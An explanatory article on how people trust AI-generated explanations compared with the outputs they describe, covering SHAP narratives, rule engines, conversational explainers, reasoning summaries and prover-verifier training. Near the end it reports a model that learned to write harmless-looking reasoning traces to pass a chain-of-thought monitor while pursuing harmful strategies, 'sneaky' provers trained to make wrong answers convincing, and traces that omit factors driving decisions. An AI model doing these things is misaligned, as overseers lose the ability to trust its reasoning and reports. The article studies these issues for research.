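# Trust in AI-Generated Explanations Compared with the Model Outputs They Describe

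## What are people trusting when a result comes with an explanation?

Many AI systems give users a result, such as a prediction, a score or a diagnosis, along with an explanation in ordinary language. Often one component computes the result and another, usually a language model, writes the explanation. Credit-scoring software, medical classifiers and chat assistants that use a calculator for arithmetic can all work this way. Either part can be wrong while the other is right. Researchers study how much people believe and act on each part, and whether their belief matches its accuracy. They draw on explainable AI, the branch of computer science concerned with making models' behaviour understandable to people, and on older psychological studies of how operators come to trust automatic machinery.

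### One loan application

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a steady income and a one-year credit history asks a bank for a loan of 30,000. The bank's model, trained on the records of past borrowers, estimates her risk of default at 0.38. The bank declines her because it rejects anyone with a risk above 0.30.

The loan officer cannot see from the number alone where it came from. The bank therefore runs a second calculation, an attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP starts from a base value, the prediction to expect before anything is known about this applicant. In the version for models built from decision trees, the base value is the mean of the model's predictions over its training data (*mSHAP*,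 2021). For this bank the base value is 0.20, and the SHAP values add up to the 0.18 difference between it and the applicant's prediction of 0.38.

| | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|
| Base value | 0.20 |
| Credit history of one year | +0.15 |
| Loan of 30,000 | +0.08 |
| Steady income | −0.05 |
| Predicted risk of default | 0.38 |

The column has to add up. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy: for a prediction $f(x)$ from $M$ inputs, with base value $\phi_0$ and SHAP values $\phi_i$,

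$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

To find the separate values, the method reveals the inputs one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes at each step. The order matters when inputs interact, so the method averages these changes over all possible orders. Suppose a short credit history counts for more in the model when the loan is large. It adds 0.13 if revealed before the loan size and 0.17 if revealed after. Three inputs can come in six orders, and the history comes before the loan size in three of them, so its average is 0.15. The loan size adds 0.06 or 0.10, depending on the order, for an average of 0.08, while income subtracts 0.05 in every order. Using a result from cooperative game theory, Lundberg and Lee show that only this averaging satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. An absent input must get a value of zero, and an input's value must not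 fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

A language model now receives the prediction, the limit and the SHAP values, and writes a narrative for the officer and the applicant:

> We are declining this application because the estimated risk of default is 38%, above our limit of 30%. A credit history of only one year raised the estimate most, and the loan size of 30,000 also raised it. A steady income lowered it.

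### Four things to trust

A reader of those three sentences may be trusting the result (the 0.38 and the refusal), the attribution, the narrative, or the whole system (the model, its data, the software around it and the bank's checks).

The result, the attribution and the narrative can each fail while the other two are sound. If a clerk typed one year where the file had eleven, the result is wrong, but the attribution still correctly describes what the model did with the input it received, and the narrative still repeats the attribution correctly. The attribution can fail because exact SHAP values are hard to compute, and common approximations assume that the inputs are independent, although income and loan size seldom are. The values can then still sum to 0.38 but divide it wrongly among the inputs. The narrative fails if the language model reverses a sign and gives the applicant's income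 as a reason for the refusal. The refusal and the attribution are unaffected, but she has been given a false reason and may spend a year trying to fix the wrong thing.

Trust in one of the four need not carry over to another, because different evidence bears on each. A good record over thousands of loans supports trust in the system, but this applicant may not resemble the people in those records. Checking the narrative against the SHAP values can show that the language model copied them correctly, but not whether she would repay. Local accuracy concerns only how the SHAP values relate to the model's output, and it holds even when the prediction is badly wrong. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, note that users can trust a model independently of whether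 they trust its individual predictions. They add that in complex work people always end up with some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, attached to particular functions under particular circumstances.

The term "right result" also needs a definition. A default risk of 0.38 is accurate if about 38 in 100 such applicants default, but it is not true or false of any one person. The refusal is right if she would have defaulted, but the bank will never know because it did not lend to her. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose answers they already know.

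### Accounts of a result and arguments for it

The bank could have sent a different text: "Borrowers with short credit histories have had little chance to show that they repay, and 30,000 is a large sum at that stage." This text argues that refusing her is correct. The argument is sensible and may well be true, but a language model could write it from the application form and the word "declined" without using any SHAP values.

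*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, calls such a text a justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but is not necessarily meant to describe how the decision was reached. The loan narrative is meant to describe that, as far as the attribution allows. In everyday English, people use "because" for both purposes, sometimes within one sentence, so a reader is unlikely to notice the switch.

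The distinction goes back to expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied hand-written rules. According to a review by Mueller and colleagues, many of these programs produced explanations that simply listed the rules they had applied. That proved inadequate, so developers began to add justifications, which researchers argued led to better adoption. The reviewers also warn that relying too much on justification can turn explanation into persuasion. The loan officer can test a justification by checking whether short histories really go with default, but she can test an account of the computation only against the model. If she mistakes a justification for an account of the computation, she will believe that the model's output depended on considerations that played no part in it.

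### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that earlier authors had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They note that when an extra component is trained on examples of written explanations to produce text about another model's decision, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

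Whether a text is faithful depends on what it is compared with. The loan narrative is faithful to the attribution because it gets the signs and the ranking right. Whether it is also faithful to the model's computation depends on how good the attribution is. A text that gave the 38% correctly but invented its reasons would be faithful only to the final answer. A clerk with the table of SHAP values can check the narrative against the attribution line by line. Nobody can check it so directly against the computation because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, a model's decision-making process is not directly observable. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. The conclusions from these tests can vary from one task or model to the next.

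Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation loses information by simplifying, and they call for a graded measure. The loan narrative, for example, lists credit history first and loan size second, but omits that credit history counted for nearly twice as much.

Asking readers cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because they can judge only whether it convinces them. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing and would make better decisions with the tool than without it, although none of the highlights has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. An explanation can also be faithful without being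 useful, if it is too technical for its reader.

Current language models may give explanations that are more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, could work against faithful explanations of the model's own answers. This is reasonable, because raters see how an explanation reads but not what happened inside the model.

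### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, though in everyday speech an officer who follows the model's recommendation trusts it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Researchers measure this attitude with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour that follows from a system's advice, and an experimenter can observe it. If the officer first estimates the risk at 0.20 and moves to 0.29 after seeing the model's 0.38, she has moved halfway to the model's estimate, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5.

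Findings are hard to compare when "trust" refers to reliance in one study and survey ratings in another. Scharowski and colleagues cite two experiments from 2019 that were both meant to measure trust. In the first, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which participants relied on the machine's prediction, and reported that some explanations raised it. In the second, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues gave participants different interfaces to a university admissions algorithm, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations didn't change it. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things.

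Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only loosely. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect whether people rely on a machine. An officer who has to clear forty files by five o'clock may follow a model she thinks poorly of. In a 2003 study that Scharowski and colleagues cite, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from recent studies that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

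People rely on an AI's predictions appropriately when they accept the right ones and correct the wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as failing to correct a wrong prediction and under-reliance as failing to accept a right one.

### Two acceptance rates

Judging whether trust is warranted therefore requires both the share of right results that people accept and the share of wrong results that they accept. An ideal reader accepts 100% of right results and 0% of wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on both measures, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 50% on both; neither can tell right results from wrong ones.

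Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 of the model's recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. She does this first without narratives, and then reviews a comparable 100 with them. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts | 48 of 80 (60%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Wrong recommendations she accepts | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
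| Her correct final decisions | 62 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

With the narratives, she accepts the model's output ten points more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, so she is no better at telling which outputs to accept. She makes six more correct decisions in a hundred only because the model is usually right. A bank that looked only at the last row would miss this and call the narratives a success. If the model were right in only 20 cases of 100, the same change in her behaviour would cut her correct decisions from 68 to 62.

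Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, borrow names for these quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. The share of right advice that people follow is the hit rate, $H$, and the share of wrong advice that they follow is the false alarm rate, $F$. Two further measures follow, where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

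$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The first, $d'$, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The second, $c$, measures the person's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and is negative for people inclined to accept. The officer's $d'$ is 0.78 both with and without narratives, while her $c$ goes from +0.14 to −0.14.

A similar pattern appears in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants saw recommendations from the language model GPT-5.1, selected by the researchers so that 75% were right. Written explanations raised the share of right recommendations that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong ones followed went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change well within chance. The odds of a correct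 final decision were about 16% higher with explanations. Mishra and colleagues caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, since they found no detectable difference between the effects of explanations on the two. However, only a quarter of the trials had a wrong recommendation, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

Published acceptance rates also depend on which cases the researchers count. The car-price figures include every case, even the many in which the participant would have reached the same verdict unaided. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which a person's first judgement differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, these people switched to the AI's answer about 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Leaving out cases of agreement gives a cleaner measure of what the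 advice changed, but those cases still matter for studying explanations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. An officer who already meant to refuse the loan may therefore be the least likely to notice that the narrative has the income backwards.

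## How are systems built that compute a result in one part and explain it in another?

In the loan example, the bank's predictive model passed its prediction to an attribution method, which passed its numbers to a language model. The language model's output did not go back to the predictive model. Developers also pair language models with hand-written rules, let users question a model in conversation, and show users summaries of a language model's own reasoning. These designs differ in what the explainer receives and in how much a language model can affect the result.

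| Design | What computes the result | What the explainer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Narrated attributions | A predictive model | The prediction and a table of attributions |
| Narrated rules | A rule engine | A record of the decision and the rules behind it |
| Conversation about a model | A predictive model | A user's question and the output of a calculation |
| Reasoning summary | A language model | That model's reasoning trace |

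### Turning attributions into prose

The loan system follows a common pipeline described in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). Software ranks the SHAP values by size regardless of sign and puts the largest into a prompt for a language model. The language model has no access to the predictive model, so it can draw only on the prompt and what it learned in training.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues built XAIstories, an early system of this kind, and described it in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on records of German loan applicants and asked GPT-4 to write about its predictions. In the prompt, they described the data, explained how SHAP works and stated the predicted class. They then asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the random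 forest could have made this prediction, based on the inputs with the largest SHAP values. They ended the prompt with a table of every input's value and SHAP value.

The prompt also stated whether the prediction was correct. A bank deciding on a loan would not know this, because the borrower has not yet repaid or defaulted. Some narratives from these experiments therefore use information that a system in real use would not have.

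Another of their tests shows what the middle stage of the pipeline adds. An image classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile. Given only the picture's contents and the classifier's label, GPT-4 suggested that the lighthouse's long shape caused the mistake. The researchers then used software to blur parts of the picture and found that blurring a cloud changed the classifier's answer. Once the prompt included this finding, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail. Both explanations are plausible, but only the second is based on evidence of how the classifier behaved. The blurring shows only that the cloud mattered, and the missile trail is GPT-4's guess at the reason.

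*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), a later system, gives the language model less information. The prompt has one sentence about what the predictive model predicts, followed by a short list of each input's name, value and SHAP value. For one house, the list includes a living area of 2,090 square feet with a SHAP value of 16,382.07. In the resulting narrative, the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. The prompt also includes a few narratives written by a user, so that the language model can copy their style. A second language model can grade each narrative, and the software can show a chart instead if the grade is too low.

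The language model can learn from the hand-written samples to add inferences, as well as to match their style. In one sample that Zytek and colleagues suggest, a house sells for more because of its "prime location", although the list contains only the neighbourhood's name and a positive contribution. That inference is reasonable, but a language model that copies the habit will add inferences of its own.

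In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) add a description of each input and its average over all cases to the table they give the language model, so that the language model can check whether a value is high or low before describing it that way. They ask for an explanation of at most ten sentences that covers only the four most important inputs. This keeps the text short, but the omitted inputs may together have affected the prediction more than those four.

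A narrative can contain errors even when the table it is based on is correct. He and Martens show a narrative about a school pupil that gives the score for going out as 5 when the table has 4, reverses the sign for weekend drinking, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. In a loan narrative printed by Martens and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in his own house, although the table lists his housing as rented. Another row, which lists real estate as his property, may have misled the model. Neither narrative affected the prediction it described.

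### Putting a rule engine's record into words

Attributions reconstruct a model's reasons from the outside, but a system that decides by explicit rules can record which rules it applied. An engineering article, *Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations*, describes a team that adopted this design after a replay test, which runs the same input through a system again and compares the outputs. The team's software wrote every output in a fixed format, without timestamps, so that formatting and timestamps would not cause differences between runs.

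The decisions stayed the same from run to run, but the explanations varied slightly. In one run, the language model cited context that was not in the input. The decision was still correct, so a test of the decisions alone would have passed.

The team first tightened the prompt and lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. This reduced the variation in the explanations but did not eliminate it. Even fully consistent explanations would not have solved the problem, because a language model can give the same invented reason every time.

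The team then gave ordinary code sole authority over the decision. This code, the evaluator, checks the rules in a fixed order and can stop early when one of them settles the matter. It produces a structured record, which the article calls a Decision Packet. Suppose the bank worked this way and the applicant's form did not state the length of her credit history. The record might contain:

| Field | Content |
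|---|---|
| Decision | Defer |
| Rule fired | Required information missing |
| Uncertainty tag | Unknown |
| Inputs used | Income, loan size |
| Reason | No length of credit history on the form |

The language model receives this record and may only put it into words. For example, it could write: "We have not yet decided on your application because the form does not state how long your credit history is." It must not add that people with short histories often default, even if that is true. Separate code rejects any text that changes the decision, leaves out an uncertainty tag or introduces a new reason.

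The tags also cover stale, scarce and conflicting evidence. Without them, the system might treat missing information as grounds for an ordinary refusal, and the applicant would not learn that she could fix the problem by completing the form.

This design has drawbacks. Developers had to write the reasons themselves, and work slowed at first. It also suits only decisions that people can express as rules, which excludes the bank's original model. A rule engine can also repeat the same error every time. In an early version, a rule about high risk ran before one that was meant to force a refusal, so the system sometimes skipped the refusal. The article credits replay tests with finding this fault after tests of the individual rules had missed it. However, the simplified replay test it prints would not find the fault, because it runs the same evaluator twice and compares the records, and rules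 in the wrong order produce the same wrong record both times. The test would need to compare the new record with an earlier one or with one that somebody has checked.

The article is one team's account and gives no figures for how often explanations drifted. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured something similar in systems where a language model calls software tools, such as database look-ups, before it decides. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. The three recorded decisions agreed in 84% of cases, but the sequence of tools agreed in only 26%. For a trade with a negative price, all three runs recorded a decision to quarantine the trade, but only the first included a call to refer it to a person. An explanation that mentioned the referral would be accurate only for the first run.

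The 84% may overstate the model's consistency because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's output, and the logs do not mark those cases. Khatchadourian also compared which tools the model called, not its explanations, so the experiment does not measure how much the explanations drifted. It does show that a stable decision is poor evidence for any particular account of how the system reached it.

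The number of runs matters too. Khatchadourian works through a system that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A system that passes a replay test of two or three runs may still vary.

*SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that also keeps the language model out of the decision. A user describes symptoms in ordinary words, and a language model picks them out. Software matches each symptom to an entry in a codex, a list of diagnoses and their symptoms that experts maintain. A fixed calculation then ranks the diagnoses by how strongly the symptoms point to each one. A language model may then explain the ranking to the user but may not add a diagnosis.

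The researchers tested the ranking on 42 written cases in paediatric neurology, using the consensus of four specialists as the correct answer. The system ranked the consensus diagnosis first in 30 cases and among the top five in 37. The researchers did not report testing the explanations. They describe giving the ranked diagnoses to the language model that writes the explanation, but do not mention giving it the weights behind the ranking. Without those weights, the model could justify the first diagnosis but could not report why the calculation placed it above the second, even though the system contained a complete account of the computation.

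A system can also divide authority field by field. In a log-processing system described by Microsoft (2026), code copies fixed facts, such as an incident's severity, straight from the log. The language model answers only particular questions, such as which section of the output a log entry belongs in. Code then merges the answers into the right records by matching each entry's identifier. The language model controls the fields it fills in but cannot change the severity.

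### What separation guarantees

The explainer cannot change the result if the result is final before the explainer runs and none of the explainer's output goes back to the part that computed it. The loan officer's screen will show a risk of 0.38 even if the explanation gives 0.83. This is useful for a bank or hospital that must show an auditor how it reached a decision, because the auditor can ignore the explanation and rerun the calculation.

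The guarantee holds only if people and software take the result from the part that computed it. Suppose the applicant receives only the letter, and the language model wrote that the bank approved her loan. The bank's database still records a refusal, but she will act on an approval. The rule-engine team therefore requires the decision in the text to match the decision in the record.

The guarantee also does not cover a language model that works earlier in the chain. In SymptomWise, a fixed calculation always produces the same ranking from the same list of symptoms, but a language model helps to produce that list. If a parent writes that a child has stopped having seizures and the language model extracts "seizures", the calculation will rank diagnoses for a child who still has them. Rerunning it on the same list will not reveal the error.

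A separate explainer can still describe the result incorrectly. GPT-4 had the renter's details in its prompt but said he owned a house. A complete and accurate record makes a correct description possible and errors easier to find, but the language model can misread the record or add details that aren't in it.

### Answering questions about a model

A fixed narrative may not answer the reader's question. The loan applicant may want to know what would happen if she borrowed 20,000 instead of 30,000. She can't learn this from the SHAP values for the 30,000 loan, so someone has to run the predictive model again with the new amount.

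*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that computes a result in one part and explains it in another. A language model translates the user's question into a small formal language, with operations such as selecting a group of people, changing an input and asking for a prediction. An execution engine runs these operations on the data and the predictive model. Software then inserts the output into prepared sentences, so no language model writes the reply.

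In one example, a user asks about diabetes predictions for patients over 30, and how they would change if the patients' body mass index rose by 10. The system selects these patients, runs the predictive model, adds 10 to each patient's index and runs the model again. It replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group before the change and 69.9% after it. These figures describe the model's behaviour and are not a medical forecast for anyone who gains weight.

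In this design, the translation step can introduce errors. Slack and colleagues restrict the language model to valid expressions in the formal language, but a valid expression can still represent a different question from the one the user asked, and the user then gets a correct answer to the wrong question. Their best translator produced exactly the correct expression for 64% to 77% of questions, depending on the dataset. When a question needed a combination of operations absent from the translator's training data, the figure fell to between 24% and 51%.

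Exact matching is strict because two different expressions can return the same answer. In a separate test, healthcare workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed using the system, compared with 66.1% using a dashboard of charts. The prepared sentences repeat the group and the change that the system used, so a user who asked about patients over 30 can notice if the answer concerns patients over 20.

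*How good is my story?* (2024), which checks narratives against SHAP tables, has to assume that the tables are faithful to the predictive model. TalkToModel instead computes several attributions and tests each one on the model. It adds small random changes to the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m) \right|$$

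Here $f(x)$ is the original prediction and $\epsilon_n$ is a set of random changes, one for each input. The changes are multiplied by the mask $m$, which is 1 for the inputs under test and 0 for the rest, so the other inputs stay the same. The system computes this average for the top-ranked input, then for the top two, and so on up to half of the inputs, and adds the averages. In the loan example, if credit history matters most, small changes to it should move the 0.38 further than small changes to income. The system normally uses the attribution with the highest total, but this is only the best of those it tried and may still describe the model poorly.

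Prepared sentences can be stiff, and some developers let a language model write the reply instead. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues took conversations about loans and diabetes from an earlier system and replaced its prepared replies with generated ones. They gave the language model the user's data, the prediction, an explanation the earlier system had already computed, any earlier conversation and the user's question, and told it to use only this information.

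An instruction is weaker than the restriction in TalkToModel, which gives every invalid continuation a probability of zero. The language model in Feustel and colleagues' system could still write something the prompt did not support. It also could not run the predictive model, so it could only decline or guess when a question needed a new calculation.

Feustel and colleagues asked 20 people to rate generated and prepared replies. Experts judged the generated replies less factually accurate, while lay raters judged them more accurate. But agreement on accuracy was close to chance even within each group, so the ratings don't show which kind was more accurate.

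In some systems, a language model interprets the question and words the answer, but another component supplies the content. Vasileiou and Yeoh describe TRACE-CS, which answers questions about why a schedule has one arrangement instead of another. A language model turns the question into logical statements, a solver works out the explanation, and the language model rewords it. The solver's logic can guarantee the explanation it produces, but not the rewording. Devin De Silva's researcher page at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute describes a system that records each step of a workflow in a database. Its language model retrieves facts by choosing among prepared database queries that people can inspect, but then writes the answer freely.

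### Summarising a hidden reasoning trace

In the last design, a single language model, called a reasoning model, generates a reasoning trace and then an answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, models such as GPT-5.5 use internal reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that make up the trace, before they respond. The trace is part of how the model arrives at its answer, unlike the bank's narrative, which was generated after the prediction.

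OpenAI shows users an answer and a summary of the model's reasoning trace, but not the trace itself. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, its API guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says that for safety it exposes reasoning tokens only in summarised form. Because the model has already generated the reasoning that the summary describes, rewording the summary does not change that reasoning.

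Developers have some control over the summary. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a reply on the company's developer forum, in the thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, they can request a concise or detailed summary, or choose an automatic setting that selects the most detailed summarizer available for the model. Two users can therefore see accounts of different lengths for the same kind of reasoning, depending on the settings developers chose.

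A reply in another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, reports OpenAI's internal position that o3 sometimes returns no summary, particularly when the developer has given it tools. The reply describes this as expected behaviour, so a missing summary does not mean that the model skipped its reasoning.

Asking the model to explain its answer afterwards is no substitute for reading its reasoning tokens. According to the o3-era guide, the system discards those tokens after each turn of a conversation but keeps the visible text. If a user asks in the next turn why the model gave its answer, the model has to write a new post-hoc explanation from the same text available to any other reader of the conversation.

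A summary can misreport the trace, or it can accurately report a trace that is itself a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Only someone with the trace can check for misreporting. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can obtain the full trace from gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. It adds that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer this "for the time being". A developer running gpt-oss can compare a summary with the trace line by line, but a user of OpenAI's hosted models has only the summary.

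## Is a separate explainer more reliable than a model explaining itself?

The bank's predictive model outputs only a number, so something else has to explain it. When a language model produces the answer, developers can have that model explain it or use a second model.

With a separate explainer, developers can reward one model only for right answers and the explainer for clear writing. A single model that has to do both may get fewer answers right, because the method that works best for it may be hard for a person to follow. But the explainer usually receives only text, so it can only guess at anything that affected the answer but isn't in the text. A model explaining itself might have some access to its own workings.

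### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this effect on grade-school maths problems, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Hired checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

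The researchers then trained two models against each other in a prover-verifier game. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. In each round the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so it becomes harder to fool. The verifier stands in for a human reader who is less capable than the prover.

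Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the checkers judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those it wrote before the training, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report an accuracy of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

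Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether a reader can verify that a solution is correct, so a legible solution need not be faithful to the model's computation. In the loan example, a legible solution is closer to the argument for refusing the applicant than to the narrative of how the model reached 0.38. A reader who can check a mathematical argument has good reason to trust the answer without knowing how the model found it, but a loan officer has no comparable way to check a prediction about one borrower.

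Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax by making one text serve as both working and proof. They suggested letting one model work in whatever way gives the best answers, and training a second to turn that working into a readable proof. This would also remove the pressure to make the working look good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues that put a model under such pressure. The model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its reasoning trace, and it learned to write harmless-looking traces while still pursuing harmful strategies.

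### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built a system with two separate stages, a solver and a translator. They trained the solver, based on the small 2023 model Llama-2-7b-chat, only to get maths problems right, and then stopped changing it. The translator, which started as a second copy of the same base model, rewrites the solver's solution in steps that are easy to check. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the right answer and has to argue for a different one. A smaller model, the verifier, judges whether the answer in each text is right.

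For a problem $x$, let $\tau$ be the faithful translation, $\tau'$ the sneaky one, and $v$ the verifier's score between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if a text's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $f$ be 1 if the answer matches the solver's. The verifier's reward is

$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,l(v(x,\tau),\,c(\tau)) + l(v(x,\tau'),\,c(\tau'))\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over problems and $l$ is a penalty that falls to zero when the score matches the truth. The translator's reward is

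$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,r(v(x,\tau),\,f(\tau)) + r(v(x,\tau'),\,1-c(\tau'))\,\big]$$

The function $r$ scores any text that fits its role above any text that does not. Among texts that fit their role, it gives higher scores to those the verifier finds more convincing. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer at equilibrium. The verifier then accepts every right answer from that translator and rejects every wrong answer from any source, though real training can only approximate this equilibrium.

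The formula for $R_T$ has an awkward consequence for trust. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator earns more for making the wrong answer convincing, which is also the sneaky translator's job. In practice, Kim and Lee used a different reward. For each solution they generated four translations in the same role and rescaled the verifier's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With $v'$ as the rescaled score, the rewards are:

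| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks its role | −2 |
| Keeps its role, but $v'$ is 0 or less | −2 |
| Sneaky, wrong answer, $v'$ above 0 | $v'$ |
| Faithful, solver right, $v'$ above 0 | $v'$ |
| Faithful, solver wrong, $v'$ above 0 | $-v'$ |

A faithful translation with a score of 1.2 therefore earns 1.2 if the solver was right and loses 1.2 if it was wrong. This penalises convincing translations of wrong answers, as a designer would want if readers are to trust right answers more than wrong ones. But with only four translations, $v'$ can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer loses less than a below-average one, which loses 2 points. The translation of a wrong answer gets the best reward when it is barely more convincing than average. The translator also isn't told whether the solver was right.

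Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the accuracies of 57.0% and 56.9% differ by a single problem. Separating the two jobs therefore removed the loss of accuracy in this experiment. This is unsurprising because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and ordinary code could copy that answer every time.

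"Faithful" here means only that the final answers match. The translator is also prompted to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. One of the printed examples shows how much this can miss. Readers borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. The solver adds 42 and 126. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator lists 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without the addition. The sneaky translator lists the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. A hurried reader might well find the sneaky version easier to follow, because its answer is the number in its last step.

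Kim and Lee did not test their translations on people. They say the text generally became shorter and more structured, but the library example is shorter because it omits the step that a checker most needs.

The 22.3% for the single prover is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee point out that this model had to write its proof without first working through the problem, which may have caused much of the loss. In the two-stage system, the solver works through the problem before the translator writes the proof. Kim and Lee also changed other parts of the 2024 method, including the models and the training algorithm. The loss seems to depend a good deal on the set-up, since their single prover lost about 60% of the solver's accuracy, while the 2024 prover lost a quarter of the accuracy of the model trained only for correctness.

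### What reasoning traces leave out

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace, which a model produces along with its answer, reports what influenced that answer. They add a hint to a question, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a bank used a language model to decide on loans, and a note in an applicant's file said that a manager expected a refusal. If deleting the note would reverse the decision, but the trace mentions only the applicant's credit history and the loan size, then the trace has left out a factor that determined the decision.

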